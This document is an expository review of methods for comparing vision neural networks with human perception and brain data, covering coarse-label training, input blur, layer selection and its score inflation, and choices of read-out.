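Mehta and Bonner changed only the number of classes in the training task. To make the classes, they recorded how a trained network, such as CLIP, represents each ImageNet photograph, and found the direction along which these representations vary most. Splitting the photographs at the median along that direction gives two classes, splitting them along the next direction as well gives four, and a third split gives eight. They then trained networks from scratch to predict these classes, using the same photographs and settings as for the 1,000-class networks. An eight-class label contains at most three bits of information, and a 1,000-class label at most about ten.

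The network with eight CLIP-derived classes matched human similarity judgments better than the 1,000-class network and every ready-made network in the comparison, including CLIP itself and DINOv3. Its advantage over the 1,000-class network held for 82% of the 1,854 objects. Networks trained on coarse labels for only 10,000 photographs, about 1% of the training set, were also closer to human judgments than a 1,000-class network trained on the full set. The pattern also held in three more modern architectures, two convolutional networks and a transformer, although Mehta and Bonner trained each of those only once per condition.

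The choice of classes matters more than their number. Mehta and Bonner trained networks on coarse labels made from raw pixel values, which group photographs by properties such as brightness. These networks were less like high-level visual cortex than an untrained network was. Networks trained on labels from WordNet, a dictionary-like hierarchy of nouns, matched human judgments better than networks trained on the 1,000 classes only when there were at least ten WordNet classes, and matched cortex better only when there were 57.

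The CLIP-derived labels may pass some of CLIP's knowledge to the new network. Each label carries only three bits, but CLIP, which learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images, determined the boundaries between classes. Mehta and Bonner acknowledge this, and they also tested eight handmade classes that combine three distinctions: natural or manufactured, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. Networks trained on these classes matched the 1,000-class networks on cortical data and beat them on human judgments, though they fell slightly short of the networks trained on CLIP-derived labels. CLIP's knowledge therefore can't explain most of the effect.

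A second doubt is that a network can score well over all pairs mainly by separating animals from food and vehicles, which is close to what coarse training teaches. With ten equally large groups of objects, about 90% of all pairs would consist of objects from different groups. The count of 82% doesn't remove this doubt, because it compares each object with all the others, most of them from other groups. A test restricted to pairs within a group would show whether an eight-class network also agrees with people about which of two monkeys is more like a gorilla.

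### How much comes from the input

Some of a network's human-likeness may have nothing to do with its weights. The evidence comes from a benchmark on which people and networks sort distorted pictures into 16 broad classes, with each picture visible to the human participants for 200 milliseconds. Its main measure, error consistency, asks whether a network and a person make mistakes on the same pictures more often than their accuracies alone would produce. It is Cohen's kappa,

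κ = (p_observed − p_chance) / (1 − p_chance)

where p_observed is the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong, and p_chance is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated.

In 2023, researchers used the image generator Imagen as a classifier and found that it had the highest error consistency to date, 0.31. They speculated that its generative training might be the reason. But Imagen also shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues therefore tested a CLIP network with no generative training. Blurring the pictures raised its error consistency from 0.28 to 0.37, and shrinking them to Imagen's resolution and enlarging them again raised it to 0.35, both without changing the weights.

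If the network and the person are each right on 80% of the pictures, they would agree on 68% by chance. A kappa of 0.28 then means that they agree on about 77% of the pictures, and a kappa of 0.37 means that they agree on about 80%. This difference in behaviour is modest, but it halves the remaining gap between how well networks agree with people and how well people agree with each other.

Most of Imagen's score, which had looked like an effect of the task, probably came from a resizing step that nobody had counted as a factor. This also makes the factors harder to separate, because a fixed blur in front of a network acts both like an extra first layer, which would make it part of the architecture, and like a change of stimulus. As with clean and degraded gratings, whether to add the blur depends on which part of the visual system the network models. A tester who adds it should do so for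 every network in the comparison.

Training can also introduce blur. Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on images that imitated how children's vision starts out poor and sharpens as they grow. According to Wolff and colleagues, this kind of training gave a competitive shape bias on the same benchmark. Shape bias is measured with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. It is the share of answers that match the shape among those that match either the shape or the texture, and people score 0.96.

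A high shape bias is weaker evidence of human-likeness than error consistency, because the measure discards every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture. A network could name a few shapes correctly, give answers that match neither cue for all the other images, and still have a high shape bias. Another team's networks, trained on blurred images, stayed below 0.2 on error consistency. Wolff and colleagues found that blurring images at test time improved alignment more than training on blurred images did.

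### Why the studies seem to disagree

Muttenthaler and colleagues found that network size has essentially no effect, while Raugel and colleagues found that it has one. Both can be right, because a gain of 0.011 from 50 times as many weights is detectable when the networks are otherwise identical but would disappear among networks that also differ in training data and objective. The two teams also used different human data, and size could matter for predicting the prefrontal cortex without mattering for odd-one-out judgments. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf scored more than 600 networks on eight sets of brain recordings and found that the gains from more pretraining level off.

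The read-out accounts for other disagreements. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021), in *Limits to visual representational correspondence*, compared 14 convolutional networks with fMRI data using RSA, which fits no weights. The networks fully captured the lower-level representations of real objects but not the higher-level ones, whatever their architecture or training. By contrast, Storrs and colleagues reported in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict*, published the same year, that all their networks predicted a high-level visual area well once the researchers had trained them and fitted them to the brain data. The fitting is the important difference. Conwell and colleagues likewise reported that reweighting a network's features substantially improved its predictions.

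Fitting also shrinks the differences between networks, because the fitted weights make up for some of them. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that their linear transformation made the scores of networks with different objectives more alike. A study that fits weights will therefore tend to find that a network's design matters less. In Mehta and Bonner's data, however, coarse training matched 1,000-class training in high-level cortex with as few as eight classes under RSA, whereas it needed 32 when they fitted weights for each voxel.

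Many unlike networks may score alike because they share the few dimensions that matter most to the score. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, looked for dimensions common to networks with different architectures, tasks and training data. They could reduce each network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions with little effect on its similarity to the brain. If that is right, the usual scores mostly measure what all these networks share, and a finding that architecture makes no difference may only show that the score is insensitive to the differences.

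### Does architecture matter more for early vision?

One possible way to reconcile the results is that architecture matters more for early vision, while data and task matter more for high-level judgments. The claim about high-level judgments has good support. Changing the objective or the labels while keeping the architecture fixed clearly changed the odd-one-out results, and coarse training had its effect in four different architectures. The choice of images matters too. In *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity*, networks with the same architecture predicted high-level visual regions better after learning from varied photographs of objects or places than after learning from faces alone.

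Mehta and Bonner provide most of the support for the first half. In their study, training made little difference to the scores for early visual cortex, and the untrained network scored highest in macaque V1. They attribute this to convolution and pooling (the merging of neighbouring responses), which make even a network with random weights respond to local patterns, somewhat as V1 does.

But this shows that training adds little, not that the choice of architecture matters a lot. Showing that requires comparing architectures, and Mehta and Bonner's results for early visual cortex come from a single convolutional design. Two of Raugel and colleagues' findings also count against a large role for architecture there. Size, the aspect of architecture that they varied, mattered least in V1 and V2, and the type of training image made a significant difference in V1. The toy autoencoders count against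 it as well, since changing their task changed their contrast sensitivity, a property of very early vision.

The two studies probably disagree about the effect of training because they tested different architectures. The brain data and the read-out are unlikely explanations, because both teams used the same fMRI recordings, and Mehta and Bonner got the same result in early cortex when they also fitted weights for each voxel. A convolutional network has local filters built in, while a transformer has to learn to treat neighbouring patches as related, so training has more to add in a transformer's early stages. Raugel and colleagues' comparison of seven other networks, including convolutional ones and transformers, fits this account, because the scores varied widely before training and became much more alike after it. Mehta and Bonner could easily test the explanation directly by comparing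 V1 with the transformers they have already trained on coarse and fine labels.

Similar scores for predicting the brain are a poor guide to which layer does what. Yang (2024), in *Brain Decodes Deep Nets*, mapped the layers of several networks onto the visual brain and found that networks with the same architecture but different objectives and data can have very different layouts, even when they predict the brain about equally well. CLIP's intermediate layers followed the order of the visual areas, but those of networks trained to classify or segment images did not. Many networks also lost this ordering as they got larger. By contrast, Raugel and colleagues found higher spatial scores in larger DINOv3 networks and a similar ordering in most of their seven other networks. But a spatial score of 0.4 still allows many regions to break the order, so a tester who assumes that an early layer corresponds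 to V1 may be wrong.

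## Choosing the layer

A tester can measure human-likeness at every layer and publish the whole curve. But most studies rank networks by a single number each, which requires a rule for choosing the layer. Researchers use several such rules, and a network can look human under one and quite unlike people under another.

### Reading near the output

The simplest rule is to read from the last layer, or from the penultimate one, which feeds the final step that assigns class scores. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, used the penultimate layer of VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, because it is closest to the network's behavioural output. They compared the network with people on the odd-one-out task, computing its choices for 20 million triplets. They repeated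 the analysis at an early, a middle and a late layer, and the penultimate layer matched people best.

Mahner and colleagues reduced people's choices and VGG-16's choices to about 70 dimensions each, and two raters labelled each dimension as visual (such as "round" or "green"), semantic (such as "food-related"), mixed or unclear. Semantic dimensions dominated in people, while visual and mixed ones dominated in the network. The visual bias was strongest in VGG-16's early layers and weakest in the penultimate layer, which is the conventional choice, so the network differed from people even at the layer where the bias was smallest. They found the same bias in the penultimate layers of four other networks, including ResNet-50 and CLIP, but compared depths only in VGG-16.

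In other networks, the conventional choice of the final output can work much worse than an inner layer. In *Deep Models, Shallow Alignment*, Du, Dai and colleagues (2026) used electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp, to identify which of 200 pictures a person had seen. They trained a small model to match the recordings to the activations of one layer of a vision network, then chose the picture whose activations fitted best. Using the final output of DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, they identified 17.5% of the pictures, compared with 0.5% expected from guessing. Using the best inner layer raised accuracy by 58.4 percentage points.

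The much smaller ResNet-50 reached 40.3% with its final output. Larger networks were no more accurate than smaller ones at the final output, but accuracy at each network's best inner layer rose clearly with size. The studies of large networks disagreed about whether size matters, and here the answer depends only on which layer is used.

Du and colleagues think that the last layers discard too much information. Training pushes a network to give similar activations to all pictures of dogs, while the EEG signal also reflects contours and textures that differ from one dog to the next. Their retrieval results support this: the share of retrieved pictures from the same broad category as the target kept rising with depth, but accuracy at finding the exact picture peaked at an inner layer and fell sharply at the end. The last layer is therefore a reasonable choice for identifying a picture's category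 but a poor one for identifying the exact picture.

Part of DINOv2's gain may come from a change in read-out. For transformers, the final output was a single summary vector, while the inner layers supplied an average over all image patches, so moving from one to the other changes both the layer and the read-out. This doesn't affect the rise and fall across the inner layers, which all use the same read-out.

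### Agreement with people at every depth

A group at the University of Valencia that includes Vila-Tomás and Malo measured how agreement with people changes through a network while varying one factor at a time. Hernández-Cámara, Vila-Tomas and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of Deep Image Quality Models*, used two collections of photographs paired with distorted copies, about 3,000 pairs from each. People had rated how different the two pictures in each pair looked. For a pair x and y and a layer l, the network's answer is the Euclidean distance

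d_l(x, y) = ‖f_l(x) − f_l(y)‖

where f_l(x) is the list of activations that x produces in layer l. The score for the layer is the Spearman correlation between these distances and the human ratings.

The first comparison changed the architecture and kept the task, training images and distance the same. In AlexNet and VGG-16, two simple convolutional networks, agreement with people rose with depth and then dropped in the last two layers. In ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, which are deeper and classify photographs better, agreement had no clear trend with depth. The simple networks also reached higher agreement than the deeper ones.

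Hernández-Cámara and colleagues attribute the difference to skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and combine it with the output. This is plausible because skip connections keep early signals available late in the network, so a layer's position is a weaker guide to how much processing a signal has had. But the five networks also differ in many other ways, and only two of them lack skip connections.

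Both studies tested VGG-16, but the best layer differed. For odd-one-out judgments, the penultimate layer was the best of four, while for visible distortion, the match to human judgments peaked before the last two layers. The later decline is probably because a classifier has to recognise a dog despite noise or compression, so its last layers suppress the differences that the raters were judging.

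The shape of the curve also depends on the task. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues compared versions of AlexNet that had learned different tasks from the same ImageNet photographs:

| Training task | Agreement with people through the network |
| --- | --- |
| Classifying photographs | Rises, then drops in the last two layers |
| Putting shuffled tiles of a picture in order | Matches the classifier in the first layers, then falls |
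| Predicting the colours of a grey picture | Rises slowly, always below the classifier |
| Sorting pictures into automatically formed clusters | Stays near the level of raw pixels throughout |

A fifth version, trained to detect how far a picture had been rotated, did as well as the classifier, but it had started from the classifier's weights. Reading from the second half of AlexNet would favour the classifier over the tile-sorting network, which does best in earlier layers. The result of comparing the two tasks at any one layer therefore depends partly on which layer the tester chose.

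The training images mattered less. AlexNet trained on ImageNet agreed with people slightly better than versions trained on photographs of places or on 50,000 tiny pictures, and Li and colleagues' autoencoders likewise gave similar results for photographs and cartoons. The best result came from the fifth layer of the AlexNet classifier. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues identified that layer using the same ratings they scored it with, which would be a problem if they had reported only the best layer. They plotted every layer, so readers can compare it with the neighbouring ones.

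### Layers designed to stand for a stage of vision

Some researchers avoid searching for a layer by designing the network so that its parts correspond to stages of the visual system. CORnet-S, from 2019, has four blocks named after the visual areas V1, V2, V4 and IT (the inferior temporal cortex, which responds to whole objects). PerceptNet, from 2020, follows the order of processing from the retina to V1. A tester reads from the V1 block to test that stage of such a network.

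This settles the layer before anyone has seen a score, and every laboratory that tests the network will use the same one. The design may also help. Among the image-quality measures that Hernández-Cámara and colleagues considered, only some biologically inspired ones, including PerceptNet, beat most of the ready-made networks on one of their two collections.

But a designer controls only the architecture, and training also shapes what a block computes, as in the two networks whose colour responses Vila-Tomás and colleagues compared. A block's name is therefore a hypothesis about its function, which a tester can check by looking at the neighbouring blocks too.

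### Why the best layer scores too high

Testing every layer and reporting the highest score tends to overstate a network's result, even though it seems fair to show each network at its best. Every measured score contains some random error, since another set of stimuli would have given a slightly different number, and the highest of many scores is usually one that this error has raised.

Suppose that every layer of a network has the same true score μ, and that measurement adds a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. If the errors of any two layers have correlation ρ, the best of n layers has an average score of

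μ + σ·√(1 − ρ)·m_n

where m_n is the average value of the largest of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one layer, 1.35 for seven, 1.63 for twelve and 1.97 for 25. With a true score of 0.30 and an error of 0.03, the average best scores are these.

| Layers tested | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 7 | 0.341 | 0.320 |
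| 12 | 0.349 | 0.324 |
| 25 | 0.359 | 0.329 |

The second column of scores is more realistic, because neighbouring layers compute similar things and are tested on the same stimuli. The inflation there is half as large, but it still depends on the number of layers. A simple description of the images with one layer and a true score of 0.32 would, on average, score lower than a network with twelve layers and a true score of 0.30. Using more stimuli reduces σ and therefore the inflation, so the problem is worst in small experiments.

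Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, tested whether networks trained on audio arrange vowels as their acoustics do. Phoneticians describe a vowel by its two lowest resonances, which give it a position on a plane, so the correct distances between vowels can be calculated without a network. The paper compared eight pre-trained networks, each with 13 or 25 layers, with standard acoustic descriptions that involve no learning and have one layer each. The networks' median advantage in correlation was 0.056, and Khaous and Wisniewski estimate that about 0.026 of it, or 46%, came from picking the best layer.

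The best layer also varied between languages. In the speech network HuBERT Large, it ranged from the first of 25 layers to the last across fifteen languages. Some of that variation may reflect real differences between languages, but it also happens when several layers have nearly equal scores and small errors determine which scores highest. A tester who reports that human-likeness "appears at layer 5" should therefore show how much higher layer 5 scores than the others.

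### Choosing on one set of stimuli and scoring on another

The standard remedy is to use some of the data to choose the layer and report its score on the rest. Chance errors that favored the layer in the first set shouldn't favor it in the second, so they no longer inflate its score. Mehta and Bonner did this for all their human and monkey data. For the odd-one-out judgments, they used 370 of the 1,854 object concepts to choose a layer and the other 1,484 to score it. For the fMRI data, they chose the layer using up to 1,000 pictures per participant that no other participant had seen, averaging the scores over the eight participants. They then scored that layer on 907 pictures that all eight had seen.

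Each network could use a different layer for each brain region, but within a region it used the same layer for all participants. The candidates were seven layers in the AlexNet-style network, nine or ten in the larger convolutional networks and twelve in the transformer. They did not include the final class scores, which would have had very different widths in the 1,000-class and eight-class networks.

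Holding back stimuli can make the reported score too low. Suppose a network has two layers with true scores of 0.33 and 0.30, and the error is again 0.03, independent for each. The worse layer then scores higher on the selection data about 24% of the time, so the average reported score is 0.323, below the best layer's true 0.33. Reporting the higher of the two scores on the same data would give 0.336 on average. The two methods are off by about the same amount here, but the held-back score is too low on average rather than too high, and its error doesn't grow with the number of equally good layers.

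Choosing a layer also adds uncertainty that the usual error bars leave out. Mehta and Bonner computed their error bars by repeatedly resampling the reporting stimuli with the chosen layer fixed. They trained each AlexNet-style network three times from different random weights, and in the odd-one-out comparison, the layer chosen for one of the three 1,000-class networks was later than the layer chosen for the other two. This made the scores of those three networks vary more than the scores of the coarsely trained ones. Every coarsely trained network still scored higher than every 1,000-class network, so their conclusion doesn't depend on this variation, but it might have if the gap had been smaller.

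Mehta and Bonner's procedure shows that a layer's score carries over to pictures outside the selection set, but it tests this only on the same eight participants. Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by their match to primate brain recordings and behaviour, puts more separation between the data used to choose a layer and the data used to test it. In the mid-2020s, its open-source code tried the candidate layers on publicly released recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT, assigned the best layer to each area, and kept that assignment for further recordings. Each chosen layer is then matched to a fixed brain area, and later tests can contradict that match. However, the assignment depends entirely on the first dataset, so a layer that wins narrowly there, perhaps because of the particular pictures, stays matched to that area in all later tests.

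Du and colleagues compared layers on the same 200 test pictures that they used for their results, a comparison they describe as exploratory. Their headline accuracy of 82.6%, from layer 28 of a large transformer called InternViT, is therefore probably a little too high. However, they kept the same layer for a second dataset, of MEG recordings from four people, and reached 48.0%, against 32.2% for the best earlier method. Selection error cannot explain that gain, because those recordings played no part in the choice of layer. A gap of 58 points is also far too large to come from picking among ten or so layers.

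### The same relative depth in every network

Splitting the stimuli removes the inflation from random error, but a network with many layers still has an advantage because it offers more representations to choose from, and one of them may suit the test for reasons that have little to do with the network as a whole. A stricter rule is to read every network at the same relative depth. The relative depth of layer l in a network with L layers is (l − 1)/(L − 1), so the first layer has depth 0, the last has depth 1, and a depth of 0.5 means layer 7 of 13 or layer 13 of 25.

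Khaous and Wisniewski tried this rule on dSprites, a collection of computer-generated images of simple shapes that vary in known ways, such as size and position, so the correct distances between the images are known exactly. The comparison involves no human data, so it shows how the choice of layer affects a score but not whether a network is human-like. They compared three trained networks with four descriptions of the images that involve no training on other images: the raw pixels, a 64-number summary of the pixels, counts of edge directions, and a bank of filters tuned to stripes. The scores below are average correlations with the correct distances over nine versions of the test. "Held-out choice" means choosing the layer by a leave-one-out procedure, using different data from those used to compute the score.

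| | Best layer | Held-out choice | One relative depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 0.731 | 0.605 | 0.605 |
| CLIP | 0.649 | 0.561 | 0.466 |
| DINOv2 | 0.629 | 0.530 | 0.448 |
| Raw pixels | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Pixel summary | 0.568 | 0.568 | 0.568 |
| Edge directions | 0.564 | 0.564 | 0.564 |
| Stripe filters | −0.057 | −0.057 | −0.057 |
| Pairs in which a baseline contests the network, of 12 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

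With the best layer, a baseline rivals a trained network in only one of the 12 pairs, and ResNet-50 ranks first. At a single relative depth, baselines rival trained networks in five pairs, and raw pixels beat all three networks. Both comparisons use the same networks, images and measure of agreement.

The count of contested pairs understates how well the baselines do. Under the best-layer rule, a baseline has the higher average score in two pairs, with raw pixels ahead of both CLIP and DINOv2. Under each of the other two rules, a baseline has the higher average in seven pairs. ResNet-50 is ahead of CLIP, and CLIP is ahead of DINOv2, under all three rules. Whether ResNet-50 is ahead of raw pixels depends on the rule, so that comparison shouldn't be used to support any claim about what training adds.

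The middle column helps explain the fall. DINOv2 loses 0.099 when its layer is chosen using other data and another 0.082 when it has to share a depth with the other networks. ResNet-50 loses 0.126 in the first step and nothing in the second. The first loss is not all random error, because a network may represent size and position best in different layers, and the best-layer rule lets it use a different one for each. The second loss probably occurs because the shared depth suits ResNet-50 but not the transformers.

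The main objection to a fixed relative depth is that the best depth varies between networks and tasks. In Du and colleagues' EEG study, the best layer was about 32% of the way through the large transformer ViT-H/14 and about 60% of the way through InternViT. Reading both at 32% would favour ViT-H/14, reading both at 60% would favour InternViT, and the percentages themselves give no reason to prefer either. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues' curves for AlexNet show that changing the task alone can move the best depth within one architecture. Khaous and Wisniewski use the fixed depth to estimate how much the best-layer rule inflates scores and don't claim that it removes the advantage. A tester can use it in the same way, as a check on the best-layer result, and treat the comparison as undecided if the verdict reverses when the rule changes.

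### Using several layers together

If any single layer is a questionable choice, a tester could combine several. The simplest method is to join their activations into one list before computing distances. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues did this with AlexNet's three pooling layers and found little change in agreement with people.

Du and colleagues combined layers by training a separate model for each one and averaging the models' ratings of how well each picture fitted the EEG recording. Accuracy was 82.6% with one layer, 87.8% with two, and 90.8% after they added more neighbouring layers, but it fell to 90.0% with five. They conclude that the layers hold partly complementary information. Some of the gain may come from the averaging, which tends to cancel the models' individual errors even when they have learned the same thing. Averaging several models trained on the same layer would show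 how much of the gain comes from averaging alone.

Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, merge layers mathematically, with tools from diffusion geometry, which describes a collection of points by how a random walker would move among them. For each layer, they start with a table of similarities between N inputs and adjust it so that every row and column averages zero. Calling the adjusted entries s_ij, they set

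P_ij = 1/N + α·s_ij

where α is the largest number that keeps every entry from going below zero. Each row of P now adds up to 1, so its entries can serve as probabilities. A walker at picture i jumps to picture j with probability P_ij, which is higher when the layer treats the two pictures as similar. They then multiply the tables of the chosen layers,

F = P_n ⋯ P_2·P_1

so that F_ij is the probability of getting from i to j in n jumps, one in each layer. Two pictures that look alike in a single layer, perhaps because they share a background, gain little from the product, while a resemblance that runs through all the layers leaves a clearer trace. Each network ends up with one table, and a standard measure of agreement compares the tables of two networks.

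Multiplying the layers' tables together in principle removes the need to choose a layer, but the choice still matters because each multiplication brings the product closer to a table in which all jumps are equally likely. If every layer holds the same pattern at half strength relative to that uniform background, multiplying eight layers leaves 0.5⁸ of it, or about 0.4%. Khandait and Gerken therefore use at most eight layers on their vision and language tests, and choose them according to what they want to track. For the 18-layer ResNet-18, they use four layers spread through the network to track differences in accuracy, and only the last two to track differences in individual outputs.

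The results are also mixed. One test takes pairs of networks that differ only in their random starting weights and checks whether the measure tracks the difference in accuracy between them. Merging the layers raised the correlation for VGG-19 from −0.20 for the final layer alone to 0.10, but lowered it for ResNet-18 from 0.36 to 0.17. These tests all compare networks with other networks. The merged table could be compared with a table of human similarity judgments in the same way, but the method's value for that purpose is still untested.

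### Does the brain read from one stage or several?

Choosing a single layer, by any rule, means assuming that people's answers come from one stage of vision. Neuroscientists disagree about this. Some think the final stage, IT, is enough, since recordings there carry information about position and other simple properties as well as about objects. Others have found signals relevant to behaviour at several stages and suggest that decisions draw on all of them directly. A third view is that attention changes processing in early areas according to the task, but the decision still comes from the final stage.

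Singer, Cichy and colleagues (2024), in *Contrasting computational models of task-dependent readout from the ventral visual stream*, built a network for each of the three views from the same trained AlexNet, with its weights frozen. The single-readout model used the last hidden layer, and the direct-access model used every convolutional block. The attentional model also used the last hidden layer, but it strengthened or weakened features in earlier layers depending on the task. Each model learned to decide whether an object was animate and whether its outline was red or blue. In the experiment, 29 people performed the same two tasks on 120 pictures, each shown for 200 milliseconds.

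All three models beat the participants at judging animacy. On outline colour, the single-readout model did worse than both the participants and the other two models. A read-out from the end of the network was therefore insufficient for judging outline colour. This may reflect AlexNet more than the brain, because training a network to name objects does little to make it preserve the colour of an outline, while IT may preserve it.

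Reaction times gave a second test, because people should be fastest to judge the pictures on which a human-like model's decision is clearest. The attentional model's outputs predicted reaction times significantly better than the direct-access model's (p = 0.018). Its advantage over the single-readout model narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055), and the other two models did not differ from each other. Singer and colleagues conclude that attention combined with a read-out from the final stage might support this flexibility. That is a reasonable suggestion, but it rests on two tasks and one architecture, and the evidence against a plain read-out from the final stage comes mostly from the colour task.

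People may not use the same stage of processing to answer every question, so using one layer for every question may be a poor test of whether a network is human-like. Choosing a layer for each question is more defensible, provided that each choice is based on stimuli separate from those used in the test, because every extra choice is another chance to pick a layer that matches people by luck. Even choosing a layer for each question would not reproduce the attentional account, in which the question changes the signal before it reaches the final stage, because the networks in most tests produce the same activations for a picture whatever the question.

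## Choosing the read-out

Even when the tester has chosen the layer well, the read-out can produce human-like behaviour that the layer itself lacks. Vila-Tomás and colleagues use the retina as an example. Everything a person sees depends on signals that leave the retina, so those signals already contain the information needed to name objects, judge distances or read text. A powerful enough decoder, meaning a program that extracts an answer from signals, could do all these tasks from retinal activity alone, but this would not show that the retina works like the rest of the visual system. Similarly, a decoder that succeeds on layer 5 of a network shows only that layer 5 still contains the information needed for the task.

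The argument applies at every depth, since the layers after the fifth are a decoder for the fifth and the whole network is a decoder for the pixels. The tester decides where the model ends and the read-out begins. Vila-Tomás and colleagues ask whether an ad hoc read-out counts as part of the brain model. If it does, the score measures the network and read-out together. Otherwise, the read-out has to be too simple to produce the human-like result on its own, which is why they advise using the simplest one possible.

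### Fixed rules

The simplest read-outs have nothing to train, such as the distance between the activations a for a grating and b for a blank image. The Minkowski distances are a family of such rules,

d_p(a, b) = (Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

where the sum runs over the units and p is an exponent that the tester picks. With p = 1 the rule adds up the changes in all units, and with p = 2 it is the Euclidean distance. As p grows, the unit that changes most counts for more, until only that unit matters.

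Suppose a layer has two units. A blank image produces activations of (0, 0), grating A produces (3, 4) and grating B produces (5, 1). The table compares several read-outs, including weighted sums and statistics of the response.

| Read-out | Grating A | Grating B | More visible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponent 1 | 7 | 6 | A |
| Exponent 2 | 5 | 5.10 | B |
| Largest change only | 4 | 5 | B |
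| Weighted sum, weights 1 and 2 | 11 | 7 | A |
| Weighted sum, weights 2 and 1 | 10 | 11 | B |
| Mean of the units | 3.5 | 3 | A |
| Standard deviation of the units | 0.5 | 2 | B |

Every row uses the same network, but which grating comes out as easier to see depends on the rule. Among the Minkowski distances, the order flips at an exponent of about 1.85, which lies between two values that researchers use. *Human perception in computer vision* (2017) compared human contrast perception with the exponent-1 change that a pattern causes relative to a grey image, while Vila-Tomás and colleagues used the Euclidean distance, which has an exponent of 2. Vision scientists have long debated which exponent best describes how the brain pools its signals, so testers have no agreed default.

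Exponent 1 also makes sense only if individual units are meaningful, as neurons are in a brain recording. Rotating the activations, so that each new unit is a mixture of the old ones, can change an exponent-1 distance but never changes a Euclidean one. For example, rotating A from (3, 4) to (5, 0) cuts its exponent-1 distance from 7 to 5.

Cai and colleagues used cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two lists of activations. It is undefined when the blank gives (0, 0), so in this example the blank gives (1, 1), grating A gives (4, 5) and grating B gives (6, 2). The differences from the blank are the same as before, so all the Minkowski distances are too. The cosine distance from the blank, which is 1 minus the similarity, is 0.006 for A and 0.106 for B. The distance for A is so small because A raises both units by similar amounts, which barely changes the angle.

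The mean and standard deviation are examples of statistical descriptors, which summarise the whole response before comparing it. A simple version is

D(a, b) = Σₖ |sₖ(a) − sₖ(b)|

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the chosen statistics. Descriptors disregard which unit gave which response, so (3, 4) and (4, 3) are identical. That suits textures, since two patches of gravel look alike although no pebble matches, but it is a poor way to test whether someone notices that an object has moved. The tester has to decide which statistics make sense, and Vila-Tomás and colleagues point out that this decision isn't trivial either.

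### Classifiers trained on the task

A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the activations,

z = w·a + b

and answers yes when z is above zero. A training algorithm sets the weights w and the constant b from examples with known answers. In the two-unit table, the two weighted sums rank the gratings differently, so the examples that shape the weights also determine what the network seems to see. A is the more visible grating whenever the second weight is more than two thirds of the first (with both positive).

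A non-linear classifier adds a layer of its own,

z = v·max(0, Ua + c) + b

where U, v, c and b are all trained. With enough units in that layer, it can approximate any continuous function of the activations, and the retina argument then applies in full. Most researchers therefore stop at linear classifiers, partly because a single neuron can roughly compute a weighted sum of its inputs.

Even a linear classifier can do a task well without doing it as people do. Prokott, Tamura and Fleming (2021), in *Gloss perception*, rendered about 150,000 pictures of objects that were either mirror-like or nearly matte. They trained a linear classifier on each layer of AlexNet and VGG-16 to tell the two materials apart, without changing the networks.

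People classify 87.6% of such pictures correctly, so any accurate classifier will agree with them on most pictures, whatever method it uses. Prokott and colleagues therefore searched 31,500 pictures for ones that mislead people, and selected 60 on which the average human judgment was correct only 53% of the time. They scored each classifier by the correlation between its responses and the average human ratings of those 60 pictures.

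Accuracy at telling the materials apart rose with depth in both networks (r = 0.93 in AlexNet and 0.89 in VGG-16). But in each, the single classifier that agreed best with people took its input from the second layer. A tester choosing the layer by accuracy would have picked one of the last layers.

The evidence for the second layer is weaker. The researchers trained five classifiers per layer from different random starting weights. In VGG-16, agreement with people varied more among the five in the early layers, so an early layer is more likely to get the best score by chance.

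Prokott and colleagues also trained a classifier on a fixed set of hand-made texture statistics. It correlated with the average rating about as well as a typical person did (0.47), so a trained read-out can reach the human level on this test without a neural network. They then trained 2,700 new networks, the best of which reached 0.7. That figure is probably too high, because their search program selected networks by their correlation with people on the same 60 pictures.

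### Fitting the read-out to human data

The gloss classifiers learned from the true material of each object and never saw a human answer. Many studies go further and fit the read-out to human judgments or brain recordings, then test it on other stimuli. For similarity judgments, the usual method multiplies the table of activations X, with one row per picture, by a table of fitted weights W:

S = (XW)(XW)ᵀ

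Each entry of S is the similarity of two pictures after the transformation. For a layer with 1,000 units, W has 1,000 weights if it can only scale units up or down, and a million if it can also mix them.

The best reason to fit the read-out is that a network may have the right features in the wrong proportions. Suppose two networks both detect edges at every angle, but one has equal numbers of detectors for each angle and the other has mostly vertical ones. They have learned the same features but give different distances between the same pictures, so a fixed rule would rate one of them as less like V1. Reweighting the features removes that difference.

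Whether to fit a network's features to brain data depends on the question. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, suggest comparing unfitted networks when asking whether visual experience explains the mix of features in the brain. Fitting makes more sense when asking how complex a brain region's features are.

Storrs and colleagues tested nine convolutional networks of 8 to 201 layers against fMRI recordings from 24 people who had viewed 62 pictures. They reduced each layer to its 100 main dimensions and computed a distance matrix Dₖ for each. They then fitted non-negative weights wₖ so that the weighted sum Σₖ wₖDₖ matched the brain's distances as closely as possible, and scored the result on people and pictures left out of the fitting. The table shows the average share of the explainable variation in IT that the networks accounted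 for.

| | Weights for whole layers only | Weights for dimensions within layers too |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random network weights | 12% | 21% |
| Trained to recognise objects | 19% | 48% |

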